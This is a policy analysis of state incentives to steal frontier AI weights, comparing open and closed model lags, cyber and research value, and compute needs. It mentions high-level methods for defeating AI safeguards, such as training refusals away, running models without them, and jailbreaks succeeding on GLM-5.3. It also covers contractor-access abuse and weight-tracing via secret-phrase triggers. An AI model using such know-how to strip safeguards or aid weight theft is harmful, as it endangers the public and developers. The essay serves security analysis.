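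The lag was 4 to 6 months on the nine benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months on the eight with private questions. In both groups it was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since. Counting only Chinese open models barely changes the results from July 2024 onward.

The obvious explanation for the difference is that open-weight developers tune their models to public tests, or fail to keep the test questions out of their training data. This makes their models look better than they are. Epoch says the same problem may make its own estimate of 4 months too low.

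Artificial Analysis provided more evidence in October 2026, when it rebuilt its Intelligence Index so that 60% of it came from tests with private questions or answers. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 3 points behind the leader on the old version and 12 points behind on the new one. Franzen reported that Kimi had outscored GPT-6 Astra on the old index, but on the new one Kimi scored 46 and Astra scored 57. Artificial Analysis also replaced some tests with harder ones, so the use of private tests may account for only part of the change.

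The estimate of 8 to 10 months may be too high. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep private benchmark questions secret, and those companies' copies sometimes work slightly worse than the originals. OpenAI has had access to most of the problems in one of the private benchmarks, which could have raised its scores. The method also counts old gaps, because a new open model may cross several thresholds at once, including low ones that closed models passed long ago, and each can add to the result. Kimi K2.5 contributed a gap of around 10 months even though, according to the study's own discussion, the model itself wasn't that far behind. But counting old gaps affects public and private benchmarks alike, so it doesn't explain why the private gap is almost twice as large.

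The most recent estimate is also one of the lowest. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. Raschka counted back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, only because 29 more days had passed.

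The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was much further behind. Amazon published its weights on December 1, and Raschka found it 175 days behind the closed frontier. Any state that wants the best free model will therefore download a Chinese one.

Some narrower tests fall in between:

- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculated a lag of 4.4 months from data on the length of the tasks that models can complete.
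- On simulated cyberattacks, AISI found the open-weight GLM-5.2 about 4 months behind on short tasks that test single skills, and almost 7 months behind on long attacks with many steps.
- GLM-5.3, a later version, was 6 to 7 months behind on Epoch's cybersecurity index in October, according to Mantell and Stewart.
- Open-weight models were about 7 months behind at understanding photographs of furniture assembly, as Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records.

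### Why the estimates differ

DeepSeek's R1 is a good test case because several methods cover it. The forum analysis with the trend line put DeepSeek 1.8 months behind when R1 came out. Raschka puts R1 130 days behind, or 4.3 months, the same as the threshold study. Epoch's index rates R1 well above o1-preview, so it treats R1 as having caught up with a newer model. On the Progress Index, a closed model released the same day as o1-preview had already matched R1. Estimates of the same model's lag on the same day can therefore be about 2 or 4 months, depending on the tests.

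The day of measurement also matters. Raschka's 64 days is the gap on the day Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out. Epoch averaged the gap over every day from January to May, including the weeks when the newest open model was getting old. Such an average will normally be larger than a release-day figure, even if both use the same tests.

For an attacker deciding in early December 2026 whether a theft is worthwhile, Raschka's 93 days is probably the most relevant figure, because it uses current models and counts up to the present. Private tests suggest the gap is larger, so roughly 3 to 6 months seems reasonable for general ability, and more for long and difficult tasks. The gap between the two leading American labs is smaller than that, and probably smaller than the measurement error.

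### The models nobody outside can test

All these figures describe models that outsiders can use. Epoch notes that the leading closed labs sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Raschka adds that labs may have reached the scores on his chart earlier with private models.

Some of the delays are short and known. Google gave partners access to Gemini 4 Argon on September 30 and gave the public access 13 days later. Other delays are open-ended. Anthropic had no plan to release Model 2, and outsiders know about it only because the company chose to mention it.

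Unreleased models can change both the size of the gap between two labs and which lab is ahead. The true gap between labs A and B is the public gap, plus the lead of A's best internal model over A's public model, minus the same lead for B. Suppose A's public model is 1 month ahead of B's. If A's best internal model is 1 month ahead of A's public model, and B's is 4 months ahead of B's public model, then B is ahead by 2 months (1 + 1 − 4 = −2). These numbers are invented, but the public data don't rule them out.

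Comparisons with open-weight models have the same problem, but the direction of the error is easier to guess. A developer that publishes its weights can hold back a model too, but Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights within two weeks of announcing it. If the closed labs typically wait longer to release their models, the real gap between their best models and the best open-weight one is larger than 3 to 6 months. Stealing an internal model would then be more useful than it appears from public scores.

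A state attacker also starts without knowing how far each lab's internal models are ahead of its products. It might learn this about one lab from a source inside, but it would need the same information about the other lab to know the gap between the two.

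## When is a lead of a few months worth stealing?

A model three to six months ahead of the free ones could be very valuable to a government's hacking unit, which may need a skill that no free model has yet, but nearly useless to its tax office.

### Cyber operations

For some hacking tasks, a state no longer needs a frontier model. In October 2026 Epoch AI published an experiment with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in August. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on all six versions of the Firefox browser released between September 17 and October 26. The model started from security fixes that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had published but not yet delivered to users. The team spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, but after setup each success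 cost only about $1,000 in computing. That is trivial for a state that can spend $10 million on a routine operation. Stolen weights might produce attacks faster, but they would add little to what the state can already do with a model it can download.

The team also spent about $100,000 on similar attempts against Google Chrome, but those failed. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe from free models, since better instructions or a newer open-weight model might succeed. Still, a better model could be worth stealing to attack a target like Chrome.

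Free models have been weakest at long operations in which each step depends on the last. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.2, Z.ai's previous model, on a set of simulated attacks. The model was about as technically capable as closed models on short tasks, but it didn't complete any of the long scenarios. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all did better. An attacker that needed this skill could therefore have gained something from stealing OpenAI's, Anthropic's or Google's weights.

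GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap between open-weight and closed models. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it completed 3 of the 13 scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so the skill took about eight months to reach an open-weight model.

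GLM-5.3 may be less useful against unfamiliar software. In a separate test of finding flaws in open-source code, it drew on code remembered from training in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. That wouldn't help with a program whose code is secret. (Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so stolen weights might not help much either.)

A lead in cyber skills also fades because defenders fix the flaws that the better model can find. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A state that had stolen the weights that month would probably have found many of the same vulnerabilities, and would have had fewer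 to exploit as defenders fixed them.

Patches can take a long time to reach the computers that need them. Lohn points out that operators can't easily shut down or restart some systems, and that patches occasionally crash machines. A stolen model would keep its advantage longest against organisations that update slowly. But Epoch's experiment shows that a published patch can also help an attacker with a free model, which reduces the need for a stolen one.

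By September 29, Fasano and colleagues thought models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's had arrived. They gave GLM-5.3 as the example and found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic has a commercial interest in criticising a free competitor, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

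If Fasano and colleagues are right, a state that stole Mythos Preview in April for this skill would have had about four months before a free model had a similar skill. A state that began a year-long operation in April would have finished too late to gain this lead.

The lead that matters is in the skill the attacker wants to use. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, but similar on cyber tasks to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. An attacker that looked only at general ability would have overestimated how much stolen weights could improve its hacking.

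### Why restricted release raises the value of theft

If a lab sells access to a model, a state may be able to use it through a front company. The lab can prevent this by limiting the model to trusted partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but this makes the weights more valuable to a thief.

For example, suppose an attacker values a free model at 4, an account with lab A at 6, lab B's weights at 8 and lab A's weights at 10. The account is worth less than A's weights because A blocks some requests. Stealing A's weights adds 4 while the account is available. If A restricts access to its model, the attacker's best option without theft is the free model, so stealing A's weights adds 6.

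A's restriction also makes B a more attractive target and a better replacement for A. Stealing B's weights now adds 4 instead of 2, and the substitution ratio of B for A rises from 0.5 to 0.67.

This assumes B doesn't sell a comparable model. In April 2026, OpenAI was selling one. AISI found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that OpenAI reserved a more permissive version of GPT-5.5 for vetted defenders. A state without access to Mythos Preview could have tried an ordinary OpenAI account, but OpenAI might have blocked its requests or noticed what it was doing. GPT-5.5's weights might also have been a good substitute for Mythos Preview's, since both models made their jump in the same month.

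Restrictions on access can fail. According to the same essay, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to get into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic launched Glasswing. A state that could do this reliably would have less need to steal the weights, although Anthropic could cut off that access at any time.

According to Lohn, a state might also break in to steal lists of newly discovered vulnerabilities. Companies with models like Mythos hold thousands of these, many not yet fixed. A state could use such a list without the weights or the chips to run them, but the list would lose value quickly as defenders fixed the flaws.

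Anthropic still had a reason to restrict Mythos Preview. Selling it to everyone would have given the model's skills to many criminals who could never steal a frontier lab's weights. The restriction kept the model from most of them, but it gave the few states capable of the theft a stronger reason to try.

### AI research

Models now do some of the work of developing their successors, so a better model could help a state catch up in AI itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) complete research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Without help, they completed 23% of the tasks staff gave them in March 2026 and 46% in October.

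Researchers at a state laboratory with 100 such tasks would still have to do 77 themselves with the March agents and 54 with the October agents. If the tasks are equally long and checking the agents' work takes no time, the newer agents reduce the remaining work by 30%. That would be a large gain from seven months of progress, though smaller than the doubled success rate might suggest.

The gap between two leading labs is usually much smaller than seven months. If OpenAI's success rate rose steadily, it gained about 3 percentage points a month. At that rate, weights two months older than October's would complete about 39% of the tasks and leave 61% for the researchers. The older weights would still complete most of the tasks that the newer ones could.

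A thief might get less from the weights than OpenAI does. Some of the improvement may have come from better software around the model, or from researchers learning which tasks to give it. Performance also varied greatly by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). A state trying to run stolen weights on unfamiliar chips would particularly need help with inference.

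Heavy use of agents also requires a lot of computing power. Some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of AI a day. A state short of chips couldn't give many people that much computing power, however good its stolen model was.

Anthropic reported an even faster change in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. It estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based this estimate on ratings by its own models, so the exact figure deserves some caution. But if it is roughly right, a six-month lead would be very valuable to an attacker who wanted a model to lead research, because the February weights could have led almost none of that work and the August weights about a quarter.

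METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the report to show that AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress. He adds that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit further gains.

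METR's *Notes* also summarise Thomas Kwa's argument that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents have more than doubled the productivity of Anthropic's individual researchers. Kwa bases this on Anthropic's report that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as before AI. The productivity gain is much less than eightfold because writing more code doesn't speed up every part of research.

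In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer suggests another explanation for Anthropic's faster progress. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited coding agents for that. Anthropic's models had a similar acceleration in late 2025, possibly because of the same improvement in training. If so, a state would learn more from Anthropic's training methods than from having Claude assist its researchers.

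Google DeepMind's experience also suggests caution. The lab reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google DeepMind attributed the unusually good score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment.

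One explanation is that a lab must reorganise its work around a strong model to benefit from it. A state laboratory that had just stolen a model would have the same problem, with less experience and no help from the developer. But Google's best public models were more than six months behind the leaders in July, so its researchers may have had weaker models to work with. In that case, the report would be evidence that a lead of several months does matter.

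Google DeepMind's position has since changed somewhat. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

Stealing a model for research has a clear advantage over stealing it for most other purposes, because the results remain useful after the model is out of date. Banerjee imagines a state stealing an unreleased model that makes AI research five times faster and using it to get far ahead of its rivals. No evidence so far shows a speed-up close to that, but even a twofold speed-up for six months would give a state six extra months of progress.

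### Commercial and general government use

Most office work requires much less than the best available model. If a model already summarises reports and translates letters well enough for a ministry, a better one adds little. A government that wants to keep its documents private can run a free model on its own computers. Lohn notes that even major American companies use Chinese models for this reason.

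Large organisations also take time to adopt software. If a ministry needs a year to test a stolen model, connect it to its records and train its staff, free models will probably be better by the time most employees use it. The ministry could replace the stolen model during that year, but the replacement could be a free one.

Benchmarks can also exaggerate how useful a better model is at work. METR's *Notes* describe a study of recent agents' code that had passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of it. A model that scores a few points higher may therefore save its users less effort than the scores suggest.

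Selling access to a stolen model looks like a poor business too. Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia has too few chips to compete with OpenAI on price, and that the developer could respond by releasing its best model. The developer could also trace its weights, for instance by training the model to react in a particular way to a secret phrase and then trying the phrase on a suspicious service. Banerjee thinks other states might pay $100 million or more for stolen weights, though he doubts they are worth that when free models are close behind.

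A government may also distrust a foreign model. Lohn says Chinese authorities worry that AI systems can carry their designers' worldview or contain hidden triggers that the developer could activate. Stealing the weights wouldn't remove either problem. China might let a few specialists use a stolen American model but still prefer a domestic one for its civil service.

### How stolen weights lose value

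A stolen model's advantage shrinks as free models improve, unless the attacker improves the stolen model too. This shrinking advantage affects the substitution ratio if the weights are useful to the attacker only until free models catch up.

In the earlier example, A's model is 4 months ahead of the best free model and B's is 2 months ahead. We assume that free models improve by a month's worth of progress each month, and that the attacker's benefit is proportional to its lead at the time. The table shows the average lead in each month after a theft.

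| Month after the theft | Average lead with A's weights | Average lead with B's weights |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Second | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Third | 1.5 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 2 |

On the day of the theft, B's weights give half the lead that A's do. Over their useful lives, they give a quarter of the benefit, because the lead is half as large and lasts half as long. In general, counting the benefit this way squares the original ratio.

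Delays make B's weights an even worse substitute. If the attacker needs a month to get a stolen model running, it loses the value in the first row of the table. A's weights are then worth 4.5 and B's are worth 0.5, a ratio of 0.11. After a two-month delay, A's weights are worth 2 and B's are worth nothing.

The squaring doesn't apply to a skill that both labs' models have and free models lack, because the ratio stays at 1 until a free model has the skill. It also doesn't apply if the attacker gets everything it wants in the first week, for example by finding one important flaw.

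In a contest, the value of stolen weights also depends on the opponent's model. Suppose an attacker steals a lab's latest weights while the defenders use the same model. Three months later, the defenders may have a newer version, and the attacker would then have lost its parity with them even if free models had not yet caught up with the stolen copy.

### How faster progress would change this

Some recent evidence suggests that a month of progress is becoming worth more. This evidence comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better.

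OpenAI published a version of this measure for 13 models, tested on its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At the new pace, stolen weights one month behind the latest model are as far behind by this measure as weights seven months behind would have been in 2024.

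Those weights wouldn't necessarily be seven times less useful. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, though they were almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 was far more capable, so a flat loss curve failed to show a great deal of progress. Epoch's capability index also kept rising at about its usual pace until June 2026, four months after the loss curve turned.

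The faster pace may not last either. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of human research and unused computing power all at once. If that is right, progress could slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. Mowshowitz mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact but doubts it, although OpenAI acknowledges that it had little test data.

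Even a two-month lead would matter to a thief. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a UK government assessment that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks are doubling at least every four months, compared with every eight months before. A model two months behind the leader would have about 84% of the leader's capability on that scale at the old rate, but at most about 71% at the new rate.

The effect of faster frontier progress on theft depends on whether free models also speed up. Suppose frontier labs start progressing twice as fast, and A's model is still 4 months ahead of the free ones. That lead now represents as much progress as 8 months did before. If free models also double their pace, they still catch up in 4 months, so the total benefit of the stolen weights doubles. If free models keep their old pace, they take 8 months to catch up, and the total benefit quadruples. The ratio of B for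 A is the same in both cases, but each lab's weights become more valuable to steal.

### Does adoption matter more than capability?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan would give a lead of a few months much less weight. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they consider advanced AI transformative, but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects on society more than the pace of technical progress does. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the use of AI in safety-critical fields lags far behind its invention.

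Kapoor and colleagues are writing about society as a whole, but their view implies that stealing a slightly better model will change little if a state's hospitals, factories and ministries need years to make good use of the models they already have. The state would gain more from training its staff and reorganising its institutions, and it would hardly matter whether it stole A's weights or B's.

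This seems right for most of an economy, and Google DeepMind's October report suggests it may also apply to some AI research. It is much less convincing for cyber operations. A small hacking team doesn't need to retrain a civil service or get a regulator's approval before it tries a new model. It could start using stolen weights as soon as it had them running, and it may well belong to the same service that stole them.

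## Do rival models differ in their skills and in what it takes to run them?

A hacking team can use stolen weights only if the model is good at hacking and the team has the equipment to run it. Two models with the same overall score can differ in hacking skill and in the equipment they need, so even if two labs are only a few weeks apart, one lab's weights may not replace the other's.

### How much of a model's ability is general

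If models that are good at mathematics are usually good at programming too, an attacker can choose a target by overall score. If the two skills are unrelated, the attacker has to check each skill it needs. Researchers study how skills are related with principal component analysis, a method for finding patterns in a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.

The method first finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that explains as much of the variation between models as possible. If scores tend to rise and fall together, this one number predicts most of the table. The method then finds a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that explains as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on.

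Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the scores behind Epoch's capabilities index. The first component accounted for about half the variance, the standard measure of how much scores differ. The benchmarks that mattered most all had positive weights of similar size, so the component roughly measures a general ability to do well on tests.

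The second component was much smaller, and barely larger than random data would produce. Its positive weights were on agentic tests, in which a model works through a long task such as operating a computer or doing jobs in a simulated company. It had negative weights on two vision tests and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were from OpenAI, so Epoch called the component "Claudiness".

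Epoch offers two explanations for the general factor. There may be a single underlying ability, so a lab that improves it makes its model better at everything. Or the skills may be separate, and labs may work on each of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look similar either way. Epoch treats Claudiness as slight evidence for separate skills, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic programming and its models hadn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

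An attacker would notice the difference mainly in skills that few customers pay for. Labs compete for the same customers in programming and office work, so their models should be similar at that work under either explanation. But if skills are separate, two labs' models could differ widely in a skill that mostly interests intelligence services, because one lab happened to train for it and the other didn't.

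Epoch AI also compared its benchmarks in pairs using rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

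Even with these correlations, an attacker that picked its target from a single benchmark would often get the wrong model for a different skill. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.73 means that the better of two random models on one benchmark is also better on the other about 77% of the time, so the attacker would choose wrong almost one time in four.

The error rate is probably higher for an attacker comparing the latest models. Epoch's data include models released years apart, which raises the correlations because a new model will beat a very old one on almost any test. Two current leaders are close in general ability, so small differences in training can easily determine which is better at a particular skill.

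The general factor may also have become weaker. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, ran the same kind of analysis on four benchmarks for models from different periods. The first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. (These percentages aren't comparable with Epoch's half, because Epoch used many more benchmarks.)

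The last figure is based on only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm the change statistically. He also checked whether the general factor arises only because newer models are better at everything. After he removed the effect of release date, the first component still explained 77% of the variance on a set of five benchmarks, down from 90%, so models of the same age also differ in general ability.

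Krakauer then subtracted the general factor. Models that did unusually well on hard mathematics also tended to do unusually well on graduate-level science, and relatively badly on simple arithmetic problems and short programs. Some of that trade-off comes from the subtraction itself, because removing a shared factor from five benchmarks forces the average correlation among the remainders to about −0.25, and he found −0.24. How the tests grouped is better evidence of specialisation than the negative average.

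Overall rankings are still reliable for an attacker that wants a model for many purposes, but less so for one that needs a single skill, particularly if labs have specialised further since 2024.

### Two leading models, test by test

At the end of July 2026, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were too close to rank on Epoch's index. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page for the company's open-weight model of that month, compares that model with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on individual tests. Of the 40 tests with scores for both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 did better on 25 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 13. On the other two, the order depended on whether the models could use tools.

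The table below gives five of these tests. The last column is based on the assumptions that Kimi K3 is the attacker's best alternative and that value is proportional to score.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Ratio of GPT-5.6 Sol for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional work (GDPval-AA v2) | 1686 | 1747 | 1736 | 0.82 |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld 2.0) | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 | 0.55 |
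| Expert questions, without tools (Humanity's Last Exam) | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 | 0.10 |
| Hard software engineering (FrontierSWE) | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 | 0 |
| Research-level physics (CritPt) | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 | 1.71 |

OpenAI's weights would have been a good replacement for Anthropic's in general professional work. They would have been no use for hard software engineering, because the free model was better at it. For physics, an attacker would have preferred OpenAI's weights to Anthropic's.

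These ratios are rough. Kimi K3's scores are so close to both models' on some tests that an error of one or two points would change the ratio a lot. Moonshot also has an interest in making its own model look good, and the three models often ran with different software around them.

Safeguards affected some of the scores too. On SWE-Marathon, a test of very long programming tasks, Fable 5 "hit fallbacks" on 35% of tasks, apparently meaning that Anthropic's safeguards passed the work to a weaker model. OpenAI's cyber safeguard intervened on 10 of the 80 tasks in Moonshot's own coding test. A thief could run the models without these safeguards, so the public scores may understate what the stolen models can do.

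The results also suggest that Claudiness doesn't last. Anthropic's older models were relatively weak at vision, but Fable 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on five of the eight vision tests that have scores for both models, and clearly lost only one. An attacker that expects a theft to take a year can't assume that each lab will keep its current strengths.

### Hacking skills

The best public evidence on a specific skill comes from government tests of models' hacking ability. In some of these tests, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, switch off the closed models' cyber safeguards, so the results better reflect what a thief could do with stolen weights.

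The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that in spring 2026, AISI found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete a simulated attack on a company network. AISI thought hacking skills were increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently. If that is right, any lab that keeps up in those areas will also have a model that can hack, and an attacker will usually have more than one lab to choose from.

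But the comparison depended on which version of Mythos Preview the testers had. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes two versions. The early one, an internal checkpoint (a copy of the weights that a lab saves during development), was very close to GPT-5.5. The April version, which Anthropic gave to selected defenders, was much stronger. In AISI's tests, a newer checkpoint became the first model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges (simulated networks for a model to attack).

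GPT-5.5's weights would therefore have been a good substitute for the early version of Mythos Preview but a poor one for the version in use. Labs keep many checkpoints, so the value of a theft also depends on which one the thief copies.

By July the order had changed. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, followed by Claude Mythos 5. Both nearly completed the attack. An attacker that needed only this level of skill could have used either lab's weights.

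Kimi K3 wouldn't have been a good alternative for a state attacker. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that it scored near Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks but well behind them in hacking and mathematics. In a joint assessment with AISI, CAISI (2026) found that K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

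The difference was even larger on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google Chrome. Each task has several stages, and the last is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take control of the target. Kimi K3 never reached that stage, while the best models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

In July 2026, then, stealing a model from either Anthropic or OpenAI would have helped an attacker a good deal with hacking but little with office work. However, the free model Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, a network with no active defenders, in one of ten attempts, so it was already enough against some weak targets.

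AISI's newest results, from December 2026, use harder networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes AISI's hardest range so far, which has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's two newest models solved it in every completed run, but GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

A week later, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Moonshot's latest open-weight model with Anthropic's June model on three new ranges. The two did about equally well, and neither completed AISI's hardest range, presumably Zero Energy. So Anthropic's and OpenAI's summer models both failed there. By then, an attacker could download a model about as good at hacking as Mythos 5.

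Nobody has published results on Zero Energy for the newest models from Anthropic or Google, so it is very uncertain whether their weights could replace OpenAI's. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are the top two models on Epoch's index, but an attacker may need a model that can break into a well-defended network. If Anthropic's newest weights can do this, they would fully replace OpenAI's for that purpose. If they can't, they might be worth no more than the free model, and the attacker couldn't tell this from their overall score.

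### Breaking codes

Anthropic's (2026) joint statement with OpenAI, published on December 5, gives rarer evidence because it concerns models that outsiders can't test. In recent months, each company's researchers were testing unreleased models when they discovered mathematical flaws in some of the cryptography that internet security relies on. Neither company's discovery depended on the other's. The flaws don't affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public.

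Flaws in widely used cryptography are very hard to find because specialists have already spent decades looking for them. If one lab had been far ahead, it would probably have found weaknesses well before the other found any. The statement therefore suggests that Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal models are fairly close in at least one advanced and dangerous skill.

Before December, the public evidence of skill at cryptographic research pointed mainly to Anthropic's models. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how the company's researchers used Mythos Preview to find two new attacks. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. A state that read the post might have concluded that it needed Claude's weights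 for this kind of research, when OpenAI's might have worked equally well.

The evidence for parity has gaps. The companies are withholding their methods (which may themselves be worth stealing) and the exact dates of their discoveries, so one company could have been several months ahead. They also haven't disclosed whether they found the same weaknesses or how much their human researchers contributed. If the two models are good at finding different weaknesses, an attacker that had already stolen one would still have a reason to steal the other.

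Both companies are adding safeguards to stop their models, including those that only staff can use, from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards reduce what a state could do with an account or a cooperative employee, which makes the weights more valuable by comparison. The companies also say they have tightened security around their most capable models.

### Refusals and skills the model never learned

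A model may fail a dangerous task because it refuses or because it lacks the skill. A thief can often train refusals away, as AISI notes, so two labs' models that differ only in how often they refuse would be close substitutes once stolen.

Missing knowledge is harder to fix, because the thief has to teach the model. A lab could deliberately create such a gap by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. If AISI is right that hacking skill is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming, this might weaken the skill without eliminating it, because the lab would still want its model to be good at programming.

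Suppose lab A filters such material out of its training data and its model scores 80% on a hacking test. Lab B's otherwise identical model, trained without the filter, scores 90%, and the best free model scores 30%. Filtering doubled the failure rate from 10% to 20%, but lab A's model still scores 50 points higher than the free one.

If value is proportional to the score on this test, A's filtered weights have a substitution ratio of 50/60, or 0.83, for B's. An attacker would somewhat prefer B's weights but would still have a strong reason to steal either.

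The average could hide a larger effect on particular tasks. If most of the lost points came from one difficult technique, the filtered model might be useless to an attacker that needed that technique. A state is better placed than a criminal to restore what a developer removed, because its hacking service can use its experts and records of its own operations to train the stolen model. This would take time, though, and free models might have improved by then.

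Filtering would probably work better on knowledge that a model can't derive from its other skills. For example, programming skill helps with hacking more than general chemistry helps with obscure laboratory techniques. A lab that wants to make its weights less attractive would therefore gain more from filtering some subjects than others, and an attacker would need to know which subjects each lab had filtered.

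### How many chips a stolen model needs

A state that steals a model with the right skills also needs enough memory to run it. Chips calculate quickly only with numbers stored in their own memory, so the weights must normally all fit in the combined memory of the chips running the model. Frontier labs don't usually publish the size of their best models, but Kimi K3 gives an idea of the scale.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. If each is stored in one byte, the weights take up 2,800 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a state would need at least 20 of these chips just to hold the weights.

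Moonshot actually stores most of the parameters in four bits, or half a byte, each. Forkast gives the size of the published weights as 1.4 terabytes, half the figure above. Ten H200s could hold that, with 10 gigabytes to spare. Someone who stole a model that uses more bits per parameter could compress it in a similar way, but it might lose some quality. Moonshot avoided much of that loss by preparing Kimi K3 for the smaller format late in training.

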